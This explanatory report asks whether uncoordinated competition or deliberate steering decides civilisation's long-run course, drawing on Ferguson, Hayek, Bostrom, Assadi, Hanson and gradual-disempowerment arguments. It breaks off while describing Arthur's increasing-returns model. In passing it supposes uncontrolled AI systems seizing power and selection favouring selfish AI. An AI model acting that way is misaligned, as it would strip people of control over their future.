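# Does unplanned private development determine the long-term course of civilisation?

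## What the question asks, and the terms needed to answer it

The long-term course of civilisation is the path of its broadest features over centuries, millennia and longer: what technology people have, who holds power over them, what they value and whether they survive. Economists, historians and philosophers disagree about what determines these features. Some think competition among firms, states and individuals does, regardless of what anyone prefers. Others point to accidents, and still others think people acting together can set the direction, at least in certain periods.

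Brasília and London show, on a small scale, the difference between planned and unplanned development. Lúcio Costa drew the plan of Brasília in 1957, before the city had inhabitants, and the Brazilian government built the centre largely as he drew it. Nobody designed the layout of modern London as a whole. It resulted from the separate decisions of traders who settled near a river crossing, landlords who divided fields into plots, and builders who put up what they thought would sell. The question is whether civilisation as a whole grows the way London did, and if so, whether it must.

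"Unplanned" is a slightly misleading word for London, because every builder had a plan, often a detailed one, even though nobody planned the city as a whole. In the same sense, unplanned private development is the combined result of many firms and individuals pursuing their own aims, with no one directing the whole. Deliberate steering is coordinated action intended to change where civilisation, or one technology, ends up. The default outcome is what happens if nobody attempts this.

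The distinction between planned and unplanned development is less clear when someone sets up a competition on purpose. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses "evolutionary futures", in which competition leads to outcomes that almost no one would have chosen. It distinguishes competition that an actor sets up for a purpose from competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions. A legislature that breaks up a monopoly so that firms will compete has steered development, even though it leaves prices and products to the firms.

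### Order without a designer

The idea that societies can have a structure nobody designed is old. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson argued that people who are only trying to remove some inconvenience bring about results they could not have imagined. For example, the man who first claimed a field for himself and his heirs did not see that he was laying the foundation of civil law. Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He therefore distrusted stories about great founders. He thought the governments of Rome and Sparta probably grew out of the situation and character of their peoples, and that later generations credited Romulus and Lycurgus with practices already in use.

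The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) explains how such an order can work. The knowledge an economy depends on (which machine stands idle, which ship is sailing half empty) is scattered among many people, and much of it cannot be captured in statistics, so no central planner can have all of it. Prices still let people act on it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on tin or switch to substitutes, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Hayek thought the dispute was about who should plan, and he described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons".

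This is a strong argument about how to use resources for the ends people already have, but a weaker guide to the far future. The price of tin reflects how scarce tin is, not where the civilisation using it is heading. Still, the argument raises a problem for anyone who wants to steer civilisation. Assadi concedes that humanity would need much better coordination and much more knowledge of long-run consequences to choose its future, and leaves open whether it could get that knowledge.

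Ferguson and Hayek also differ on how much the outcome of development that nobody designed depends on luck. Ferguson wrote that the seeds of every form of government lie in human nature and ripen in their season, which suggests that peoples in similar situations will end up with similar governments. Hayek thought that people had happened to stumble on the price system, and that without it some altogether different type of civilisation might have developed.

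### Convergence, accident and choice

This report distinguishes three explanations for an outcome. Convergence means that different starting points or choices lead to the same outcome. Accident means that the outcome could easily have been different if earlier events had gone differently, and that nobody intended the difference. Choice means that people aimed at the outcome, acted together to get it, and would not have got it without doing so.

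One stretch of history can contain more than one of these. In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) considers the westward expansion of the United States. Which regions gained population in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous three years, and so on the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. But Page suggests that people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold. The order in which regions were settled was therefore accidental, even though the continent might have been settled in any case.

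Convergence and accident both leave the future unchosen, but they have opposite implications for anyone who wants to change it. If histories converge, a small intervention has no lasting effect, because the process returns to its course unless the underlying conditions change. A small intervention at the right moment could redirect history if the outcome is an accident. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, defines contingency in these terms, so that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions.

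However, sensitivity to small causes is not enough for control, because when a small cause can redirect events, it is also hard to foresee which way it will send them. Steering events requires both that sensitivity and a reason to believe they will go the right way.

None of this depends on whether the universe is deterministic. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, a study of how historians explain science, points out that histories with nearly identical beginnings can diverge in a deterministic world, and that histories can repeatedly converge in a world with chance. The fact that someone tried to assassinate Archduke Franz Ferdinand in June 1914 does not settle whether he lived. The historical question is whether the histories in which he lived also lead to a world war.

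Choice also needs a test, because intention alone is not enough. A ruler can order something that would have happened anyway, which was Ferguson's complaint about the founders. A planner can also change history in a direction they never intended, and that counts as accident. *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* documents that scholars use "contingency" for both chance and free human agency, so readers cannot tell from the word alone whether a writer means luck or decision.

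### Four different things that might be settled

"The future" covers at least four things: which technologies exist, when they arrive, who holds power, and which values prevail. A claim shown to hold for one may not hold for the others.

Suppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work as well as or more cheaply than people, would eventually arrive under any government. It could still come this decade or in fifty years. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *On the value of advancing progress* (2024), treats timing and destination as separate matters, and argues that whether it is good to arrive sooner depends on whether humanity's end also comes sooner. Who holds power would also remain open. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers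 whether the United States or China becomes dominant after someone builds AI far beyond human ability. The long-run future might differ between these cases even though the technology is the same.

Conversely, it might be undecided who will hold power, even though the same values would prevail whoever holds it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes two ways values could converge like this. Darwinian pressure could push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, or moral reflection could reliably lead it to some higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.

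The four claims are separate, but they affect one another. A technology that was bound to come can still give lasting power to whichever country happens to lead when it arrives, so chance timing can decide who holds that power. This is one reason to doubt that "nothing anyone did made a difference" follows from "someone was going to build it".

### Path dependence and lock-in

Contingency means that an outcome could easily have been different. Path dependence is the more specific claim that where a process ends up depends on the order of early events, including small ones. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) adds that a course of action, once begun, can become almost impossible to reverse.

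Page complains that "path dependence" has become a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and distinguishes two kinds. A process is outcome-dependent if what happens in one period depends on what happened earlier. It is equilibrium-dependent if the long-run distribution of outcomes depends on what happened earlier. Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not the reverse. Page's example of outcome dependence alone is early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat at any time depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often. Claims about the far future require equilibrium dependence, and much of the evidence that "history matters" shows only outcome dependence.

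Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the world locks in at some time if there was real doubt beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of possibilities has more than a trivial probability. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still cannot predict the weather. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event, as does the moment when independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. Nobody need have chosen this dispersal, so lock-in can happen without being planned. If all histories led to the same long-run outcome, nothing could lock in, because the observer would have known that outcome from the start.

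Ord had earlier defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this definition because it depends on who counts as able to make the change. For example, a population designed to dislike some reform could carry it out at any time but never will. They admit that their own definition has a drawback, which is that it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought for a very long time and would still listen to a new argument.

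Forethought's essay calls this the best available definition of "lock-in", but MacAskill still finds the term awkward because no clear line separates a large reduction in uncertainty from a modest one. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", which has three conditions. First, the effect would not have occurred if history had gone slightly differently. Second, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long. Third, it must predictably change the expected value of the future, even the very distant future. This third condition rules out most accidents. A chance meeting in the year 1200 may have changed who is alive today, and much else, but nobody could have predicted whether the changes would be for better or worse.

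### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) offers three measures of how much an event matters in the long run. Significance is the average value that a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time which depends on the event, because the state of affairs would otherwise have been absent. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, put this into symbols. Let V be the total value the state of affairs contributes, T its duration given the event, and ΔV and ΔT the differences the event makes to each. Then:

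- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

Multiplied together, the three give ΔV, the value due to the event.

Suppose an institution could exist in any of four periods, and would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in them. It exists in all four if the event happens, but only in periods 2 and 3 otherwise. Persistence is 4. Contingency is 1/2, since the institution's existence in two of the four periods depends on the event. Those two periods, 1 and 4, add 1 + 8 = 9 units, so significance is 9/2 per period. The product of the three terms is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9.

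The measures are multiplied together, so a contingency near zero removes almost all the effect of the others. If an inventor brings forward by ten years a device that people then use for a thousand years, the contingency is 1/100, however important the device is. Convergence, in these terms, is the claim that contingency is low. Under uncertainty the framework uses expected values, which makes accident look less promising to someone trying to steer history. If an intervention is as likely to do harm as to do an equal amount of good, the expected change is zero, even when all of later history depends on it. MacAskill and colleagues note that the definitions make most sense when an event mainly changes how long something lasts, rather than what it is like.

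### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can rerun history, and each kind of evidence only partly makes up for that. With a mathematical model, researchers can prove that certain assumptions are enough to produce convergence, or to let an early accident determine the result, but not that real firms and states satisfy those assumptions. Laboratory experiments come closest to a rerun, because researchers can start several groups from the same conditions and see whether they end in the same place. However, the groups are small, and nobody in them is fighting for territory or a livelihood.

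The record of invention is evidence about which technologies exist and roughly when they appear. If several people invent a device independently, its invention probably did not depend on any one of them. Who gains power from the device, and what they do with it, may still depend on individuals. The record is also one-sided, because it includes only devices that someone invented.

Statistical studies can find that places that went through some event centuries ago still differ from places that did not. This difference is outcome dependence, but it does not by itself show that the long-run equilibrium has moved, because a gap that is slowly closing can look permanent when measured only once. *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* distinguishes processes in which early conditions continue to matter from those in which only recent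 history matters.

The opposite inference is also shaky. The effects of most past actions have faded, but the effects of present actions may not wash out, meaning fade until they make no predictable difference. MacAskill replies in the Forethought essay that a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still settles in a slot, so past instability does not prove that instability will continue. The comparison does not show that civilisation has stable states it could settle into, which requires a separate argument about technology.

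Case histories show people trying to stop or redirect a technology, but interpreting them requires judging what would have happened otherwise. A treaty followed by restraint, for example, is poor evidence of steering if no government much wanted the weapon. Ben-Menahem argues in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning* that historians cannot do without such judgements, because they are part of what it means for a person or an event to make a difference. Bouterse observes that much also depends on what counts as historically possible and as significantly different. Two historians can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether an outcome was inevitable, because one of them regards a twenty-year delay as a different history.

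Observers of AI development in 2026 can see closely who is making decisions and under what pressure, but the outcome is still unknown. Arguments about lock-in have less evidence to draw on, because they concern institutions nobody has built. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that extremely stable institutions would be feasible, and say much less about whether anyone will create them. The hinge of history hypothesis, the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, is even harder to check, because it compares them with people who do not yet exist.

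## The argument that competition decides the future

The main argument for convergence comes from evolutionary biology, but people also apply it to firms, states and customs. Actors differ in what they want and how they behave, and some behaviour brings in more land, money, soldiers or followers than others. Actors who gain resources expand, while their rivals copy them or lose ground. Over time, anything that uses resources without bringing in more will make up a shrinking share of the world, even if almost everybody values it.

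This can happen without anyone being greedy. A shopkeeper who opens on Sundays may only want to pay the rent, but if Sunday opening is profitable enough, the street will eventually consist of shops that open on Sundays. The argument holds only if the differences between actors last and affect who expands, and if nobody can stop the process.

### How small advantages add up

Suppose that firms following some practice produce 1% of an economy's output, and that their output grows by 1% a year relative to everyone else's. The ratio of their output to the rest starts at 1/99 and rises by a factor of 1.01 each year. They produce half of the total when this ratio reaches 1:

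(1/99) × 1.01^t = 1, so t = ln 99 / ln 1.01 ≈ 462 years

Suppose the groups that adopt a practice start with 1% of the economy's output, and their output relative to everyone else's rises by 1% a year. They produce half of all output after about 462 years and 99% after another 462. With an advantage of 0.1% a year, getting from 1% to half would take about 4,600 years, and with an advantage of 10% it would take only 48. The growth rate of the economy as a whole doesn't affect these times.

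Shakespeare was born about 462 years before 2026, and few institutions have lasted unchanged since then. But 462 years is short for a civilisation that might last hundreds of thousands of years, so advantages too small for anyone alive to notice could still matter in the far future.

The losing group need not become poorer. If its output grows by 2% a year, it will be more than nine thousand times as rich after 462 years, even though its share has fallen from 99% to 50%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes losers who run out of resources and die out from losers who survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but control an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He doubts that the losers could protect their property forever. Even if they survived, he would count the outcome as a disaster, because the winners would have taken space, sunlight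 and matter that could have gone to something better.

People obviously make uncompetitive choices, but these may not refute the argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI, cites the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even if everyone is free for a while to ignore it locally. He calls this mechanism military-economic adaptationism and offers it as a foundation for technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use that label to dismiss a claim, but Dafoe thinks the determinists and their critics can both be right because they tend to look at different scales. For example, a king who dislikes gunpowder can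 keep it out of his army for his whole reign. A historian of his court will find a real decision, with arguments on both sides, while a historian studying the continent over three centuries will find that armies adopted guns.

Competition between armies puts pressure on their weapons, but very little on the songs their soldiers sing. Competition does not select for or against features that have no effect on which societies expand, so accident or choice can determine them. The argument therefore applies better to technology and military organisation than to values as a whole, unless holding certain values makes a society less able to compete.

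### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is the change from hunting and gathering to farming. Farmers can get more food from a given area of land, so farming societies supported larger populations. As those populations grew, they came into conflict with hunter-gatherers over land and tended to win. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone lived by farming. Yet the early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond, who writes popular books on early history, called farming the worst mistake in the history of the human race. Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it, and people in the Stone Age had no way to make such a choice together.

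Assadi treats this as a plausible interpretation of the evidence, which includes genetic studies of how farming spread through Europe. The example also relies on a guess about what hunter-gatherers would have wanted. Farming eventually led to cities, writing and modern medicine, and someone who had foreseen this might have accepted several thousand years of poorer health. But if Assadi's account is right, a way of life can spread across almost all of the world while making the people who adopt it worse off for a very long time.

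Industry later transformed farming societies. Assadi describes two ways competition could have a more permanent effect. Technology might stop advancing, so that whatever practices are advantageous at that point remain so indefinitely. Or competition might change what people want, so that even if they later stopped competing and chose their future together, their choice would reflect values that competition had altered.

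### Bostrom's two bad futures

Bostrom's examples concern uploads, which are computer emulations of human brains that would be made by scanning the brains in fine detail. Uploads could copy themselves and trade parts of their minds. In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", an upload that needs to do its accounts hires an arithmetic module and gives up its own ability to do arithmetic. Later it hires a language module, and then an executive module to manage its life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so competition favours standardisation. Some uploads prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient, and the others gradually outcompete them.

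This could end in an economy full of structures more intricate than anything that exists today, none of them conscious. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, provided the machines are conscious and their welfare matters.

In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the second scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Humour, love, games, art and friendship were useful to human ancestors but may stop being useful. The most competitive way of life might be endless drudgery "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

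These scenarios seem far from modern life, in which people have grown richer and have more leisure. Bostrom's explanation is that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited desires do not fit their present surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly any men do this. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which depends on people wanting few children and taking a long time to raise them. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. Even if a civilisation expanded through space at the speed of light, its resources would grow only in proportion to a power of time. Exponential population growth eventually overtakes that, and income then falls towards subsistence.

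Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as a form of display. A peacock's tail is useful because only a healthy bird can sustain one, and a poem may show off a good mind in the same way. But much of the display in nature serves courtship, which beings that copy themselves do not need. Plenty of extravagant display is also wasteful, and these beings might have more efficient ways of proving their qualities, as professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches.

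He does not predict either scenario. Minds of roughly human design might be the most efficient kind, or standard modules might never work well together. He disputes the belief that evolution can be trusted because it has gone well so far. He argues that this record is weak evidence because beings able to look back on their own evolution will always find that it produced beings like them, even if life failed on nearly every other planet where it began.

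If the default outcome is bad, Bostrom doubts that we could stop ruthless competitors from appearing, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. He would instead change which minds succeed, for example by taxing those that outsource their abilities and subsidising those that keep them. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, and if it foresaw this, it might drop the policy before they overtook it. He therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces.

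Bostrom also discusses why the most efficient type might not win. Intelligent beings can form alliances that mix efficient and less efficient types, so a conflict would not simply set the efficient against the rest. If they could also bind themselves permanently, some who still valued art and friendship might end up on the winning side with their safety guaranteed. But an alliance that had beaten all its rivals and could enforce its own rules would itself be a singleton.

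### Three ways out

Assadi lists more ways to escape competitive pressure than Bostrom does. A world government could forbid practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. Strong multilateral coordination, in which separate powers make and keep agreements, could do the same. A community could also ignore its competitors and live as it liked if there were a strong defensive advantage, meaning that territory or resources were much easier to hold than to take.

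There has never been a world government, though the largest political units have grown from small bands to superpowers. Assadi thinks one could come about by agreement or by conquest, especially if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the others'. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%, which seems too high. Britain's rise multiplied the ratio of its output to the rest of the world's by about 17, and the same multiplication would take a country from 15% to about 75%. That might still be enough for conquest, since the outcome depends on weapons as well as wealth. A world government would also have to last, because if it dissolved after a million years, competition could shape most of the time that remained.

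Assadi's example of coordination without a ruler is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. States have occasionally managed something comparable, as in the agreement to protect the ozone layer, but they face two obstacles even when everyone is rational. One is private information, because a government that proves how strong its forces are may weaken them by doing so. The other is commitment. If two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and it therefore receives 60% of the disputed land, nothing prevents it from using its new strength to demand more.

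Better technology, such as reliable lie detection or jointly built machines that enforce treaties, might help with both. Assadi is cautious about this, citing a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote weapons-inspection software that looked sound but was rigged. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi answers that if those systems resemble today's, they may find that code about as hard to understand as humans find human brains.

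A defensive advantage can protect a group from competition. Hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet reach them by sea. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. That would be a perfect defence, but any earlier competition would already have shaped whatever lived in each group.

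### What the probabilities show

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound. In the formula, the vertical bar means "given that":

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two)

Someone who puts these at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 must accept at least a 21% probability of an evolutionary future. Someone who puts all three at 0.2 gets a minimum of 0.8%. These inputs are illustrations, and Assadi does not argue for particular numbers. A person can dismiss an evolutionary future only by being very confident that at least one of the escapes will exist. Even the 0.8% is only a minimum, because a world government might exist and fail to stop competition, or might not try.

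The probabilities have to be conditional. Suppose the most likely reason for the lack of a world government is that territory is too easy to defend. Then learning that there is no world government should make a strong defensive advantage seem more likely, so the third factor should be lower than it would be on its own. Someone who estimates the three probabilities separately and multiplies them will get a bound that is too high.

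The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three escapes are missing. Assadi presents this as a view one might take. For it to be true, selection has to be strong enough, for long enough, to push the world in a consistent direction. A world with no government, no coordination and no secure borders might instead change without a lasting direction, with each century's changes undoing those of the century before. Competition would not be deciding the future of that world, even though nobody would be choosing it.

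Finally, humanity might die out, or AI systems that nobody controls might seize power, before any of this takes effect. Assadi adjusts for this by multiplying the result by the probability that neither happens. If there is a 20% chance of such an event, the bound falls from 21% to about 17%.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues give the selection argument a nearer date and a more specific mechanism. They observe that economies, states and cultures mostly give people at least some of what they want. They think this is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed people, which is a less visible cause. When they wrote, consumer spending made up about 70% of United States output, and labour had received about 60% of output for over a century. Firms had to please consumers, who had money largely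 because firms needed workers. States needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend the vote. Even a dictator needs obedient guards, who have families to consider.

AI could remove that need. If AI makes decisions better and faster than people, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that hand decisions to AI. States face the same pressure from rival states. People as a group could lose their influence without anyone intending it, even if every AI system followed its instructions. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

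The best historical comparison for this argument is with rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income and depend less on taxes. Such governments tend to be less responsive to their citizens. This supports the idea that dependence matters, but it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer depends on its citizens at all, because these states still need people to staff their armies and offices. Norway stayed democratic after finding oil in 1969, which counts against the argument, but only weakly, because it was already a democracy and still taxes its citizens and relies on their work.

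Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI and sharing out the money would move the problem somewhere else. Citizens who live on state payments depend on the state and have lost their economic leverage over it. Owning shares may not be enough to protect them either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Rules that keep people in important roles would have some economic cost, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind, as in Bostrom's argument against local control. Kulveit and colleagues also cite MacInnes and colleagues, who studied how competition shapes the internal organisation of states and concluded that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

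None of this shows how fast the change would happen or that it could not be stopped. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, though they know of no concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

### Is selection strong enough?

Many modern practices seem to survive without any competitive advantage. Assadi mentions countries that restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, and constitutions and religions that have kept their features for centuries. One reason is that people and states far above subsistence can afford expensive preferences. Another is that technology changes quickly, and a practice that helps under one technology may not help under the next. If a 1% annual advantage lasts only thirty years, it raises a practice from 1% of the total to about 1.3% before the conditions of competition change.

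Assadi accepts both points as descriptions of the present but doubts that they will hold. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth per person must eventually stop, and population growth could then bring incomes back down to subsistence. Technology may also stop changing, which would give selection time to take effect. Both possibilities depend on limits that could be very far off. Until then, wealth changes what selection favours rather than ending it. When few people die young, groups grow mainly by having children who stay in the group. A religious community that made up one ten-thousandth of an otherwise stable population and doubled every twenty years would equal the rest in about 266 years, if each generation kept the faith and had children at the same rate.

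Another objection is that competition, though strong, does not remove good values. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman, who wrote about it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it the following year. People who want to use resources to make others happy, for example, can compete as hard as anyone and wait until they are safe from rivals before spending what they have won. Suppose that reinvested resources grow by 5% a year. A group that gives away nothing until it is safe grows as fast as any rival. Even if a group gives away 1% of its annual gains, it grows by 4.95% a year, and a rival that gives away nothing would need about 9,600 years to go from 1% of the total to half.

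This seems a strong reply to the claim that caring about others must be a handicap. It works less well for values people have to live by every day. Someone who postpones leisure for ten thousand years does not value it in the ordinary sense. Patience also helps only if the race ends, which again requires a defensive advantage or some other form of security. And the group must keep its values throughout. Bostrom points out that occasional converts to pure expansion would have to be balanced by an equal number going the other way. He adds a free-rider problem: if a million people all want good lives to exist in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to bring them about.

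Another doubt concerns who selects AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues cite Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure will tend to favour selfish AI systems. But developers train and test their systems, then sell them to customers, who drop the ones that cause trouble. This looks more like domestication than natural selection. Farmers applied very strong selection when they kept the calmest cattle and slaughtered the dangerous ones, and this made cattle calmer.

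The domestication reply shows that strong selection need not produce anything hostile, but buyers, like breeders, can select only for traits they can see. A company under competitive pressure may also be unable to keep choosing an AI system that consults its staff over one that makes more money. Even ordinary consumers may together produce a result that few of them wanted. *On the emergence of history's reins*, an essay by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas, gives the example of factory farming, which grew out of many people's separate wish to eat meat and which many people find repugnant. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's share of spending will shrink, human buyers will also do less and less of the selecting.

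### Hanson's opposite worry

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the present danger is too little selection. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver's errors are small relative to the bends. In the past, selection corrected cultures' errors. Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures, which resisted change and often faced war, famine and disease. When one of them adopted harmful customs, its neighbours soon replaced it.

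According to Hanson, every part of this has since changed for the worse. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years, so customs go out of date faster. Activists win admiration for changing norms, for reasons that have little to do with survival. The many peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Health, wealth and peace mean that cultures hardly ever die. Firms still compete, so business methods keep improving. But Hanson expects drift in norms that a person cannot easily abandon alone, such as how many children to have or how long to spend in education. He expects this drift to be partly random and partly a return to habits that farming societies had suppressed.

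He projects that world population and the economy will peak and decline, and that innovation will then stop. Small religious groups with high birth rates, such as the Amish, would come to dominate the world within a few centuries. They would then grow rich and peaceful, and begin to drift too.

Falling fertility is the best support for Hanson's claim about drift, because birth rates directly affect which groups grow. His other examples, including excessive regulation and overspending on medicine, are much weaker, because people disagree about whether these are harmful at all, and even real harm need not come from weak selection. He also assumes that the shared elite culture will last long enough for the drift to add up. Still, his disagreement with Bostrom matters for how to explain an unchosen future, because Bostrom's scenarios are examples of convergence, while drift is closer to accident,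 at least where it is random.

Restoring the old conditions would mean more poverty, war and disease, or breaking the world into isolated groups, which would greatly reduce innovation. Hanson finds none of this attractive. He has come to favour deliberate steering by governments that know how to manage culture and whose citizens value the long-run success of their group. These governments would choose to aim at what competition used to reward.

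### What keeps people from choosing

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas name three barriers that keep people from choosing among long-run futures. People do not understand well enough where things are heading or how their actions affect it, most care more about the near term, and they find it hard to act together even when they agree. Assadi concentrates on the third barrier, but a perfectly coordinated world could still leave its future to chance if nobody in it thought about the long term.

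The barriers are matters of degree. The framers of the American constitution, the campaigners against slavery and the founders of the United Nations all tried to change the course of history, and some of them partly succeeded. All three efforts had important consequences that nobody expected. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas doubt that the number or skill of an effort's supporters is enough to explain whether it worked.

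They use the term "Choice Transition" for a change after which deliberate steering controls which new forces arise. They think it very likely that some agent or coalition will eventually bring this about, and unlikely that anyone would reverse it, because whoever was steering could foresee rivals and prevent them. This is a best guess with no model behind it. Their conditions are looser than Bostrom's in that many people with different aims could make the transition together, if they were good enough at foreseeing problems and agreeing to avoid them. A well-informed liberal democracy might qualify.

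AI could make it easier or harder to steer the future. It might improve forecasts, and AI assistants could negotiate thousands of agreements that people never have time for. But Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also see how it could make steering harder. At present a company can act on its owners' values and still make money, because its competitors need time to expand and have owners and employees with consciences too. Competitors run by AI might have neither limitation.

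### Would an unchosen future be bad?

An evolutionary future, as Assadi defines it, might be worth having even though nobody chose it. Evolutionary processes largely produced the present world, which contains many good things. But how good something is differs from how well it spreads, and Assadi sees no reason to expect the two to match perfectly. If the best possible futures are many times better than merely good ones, even a modest mismatch could lose most of the value that was possible. Dafoe calls this loss value erosion.

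Hanson has described an economy of uploads in which competition favours short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people, and reviewers of his book have disagreed about whether such lives would be good. Bostrom's mindless economy is easier to judge, because if no one is conscious, no one's life goes well. He also rejects the idea that winners deserve the world because they won. If a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that a good outcome. Hanson answers that a lineage whose values cause it to die out will not be around to achieve anything, so people with long-term aims need to care about survival whatever else they want.

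A chosen future has its own dangers. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who fears that a worldwide totalitarian state could last much longer than past ones, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. Bostrom concedes that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent. Assadi also argues that the more one believes competition overrides decisions, the less one should expect a decision to stop it.

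Cotton-Barratt and Douglas quote an older objection from the writer C. S. Lewis, who argued in *The Abolition of Man* that if one generation gained the power to make its descendants what it pleased, everyone born afterwards would be weaker, however good their machines. Competition at least leaves later generations some chance of overturning what earlier ones wanted. Whether that chance is worth the risk of Bostrom's scenarios depends on who would choose the future instead, and on whether they would let their successors choose again.

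## Models and experiments on early accidents that become permanent

The argument that competition decides the future works best for practices whose advantage does not depend on how many people use them. An army with guns beats an army with spears, however many other armies own guns. But some products and practices become more attractive as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. A telephone, for example, is useless to the only person who has one, and becomes more useful with every neighbour who buys another. When two such products compete, the winner may be better than its rival mainly because more people adopted it, and it may have gained its lead through a trivial early event.

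Increasing returns can arise because users of the same standard can work together, or because engineers improve a machine by watching people use it. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead, such as hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use the best dam sites first.

The economist Alfred Marshall knew in the nineteenth century that if large firms have lower costs, one firm should end up with the whole market. He could not work out which one, and wrote that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, took the analysis further.

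### Arthur's model

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) sets out a model that became famous after Arthur published a version of it in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose between them one by one, as their old machines wear out, and can neither wait nor change their minds. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but nobody can predict the order in which they will choose. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody cuts prices or advertises.

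Suppose each person values their preferred option at 10 and the other at 8, and every earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its value. The first person takes their favourite. If someone who prefers B arrives when A is ahead by one, B is worth 10 to them and A is worth 9, so they still take B. At a lead of two the options tie, and we assume people then take their favourite. At a lead of three, A is worth 11 to someone who prefers B, and B is worth 10, so they take A. Everyone who comes afterwards does the same, and the lead keeps growing.

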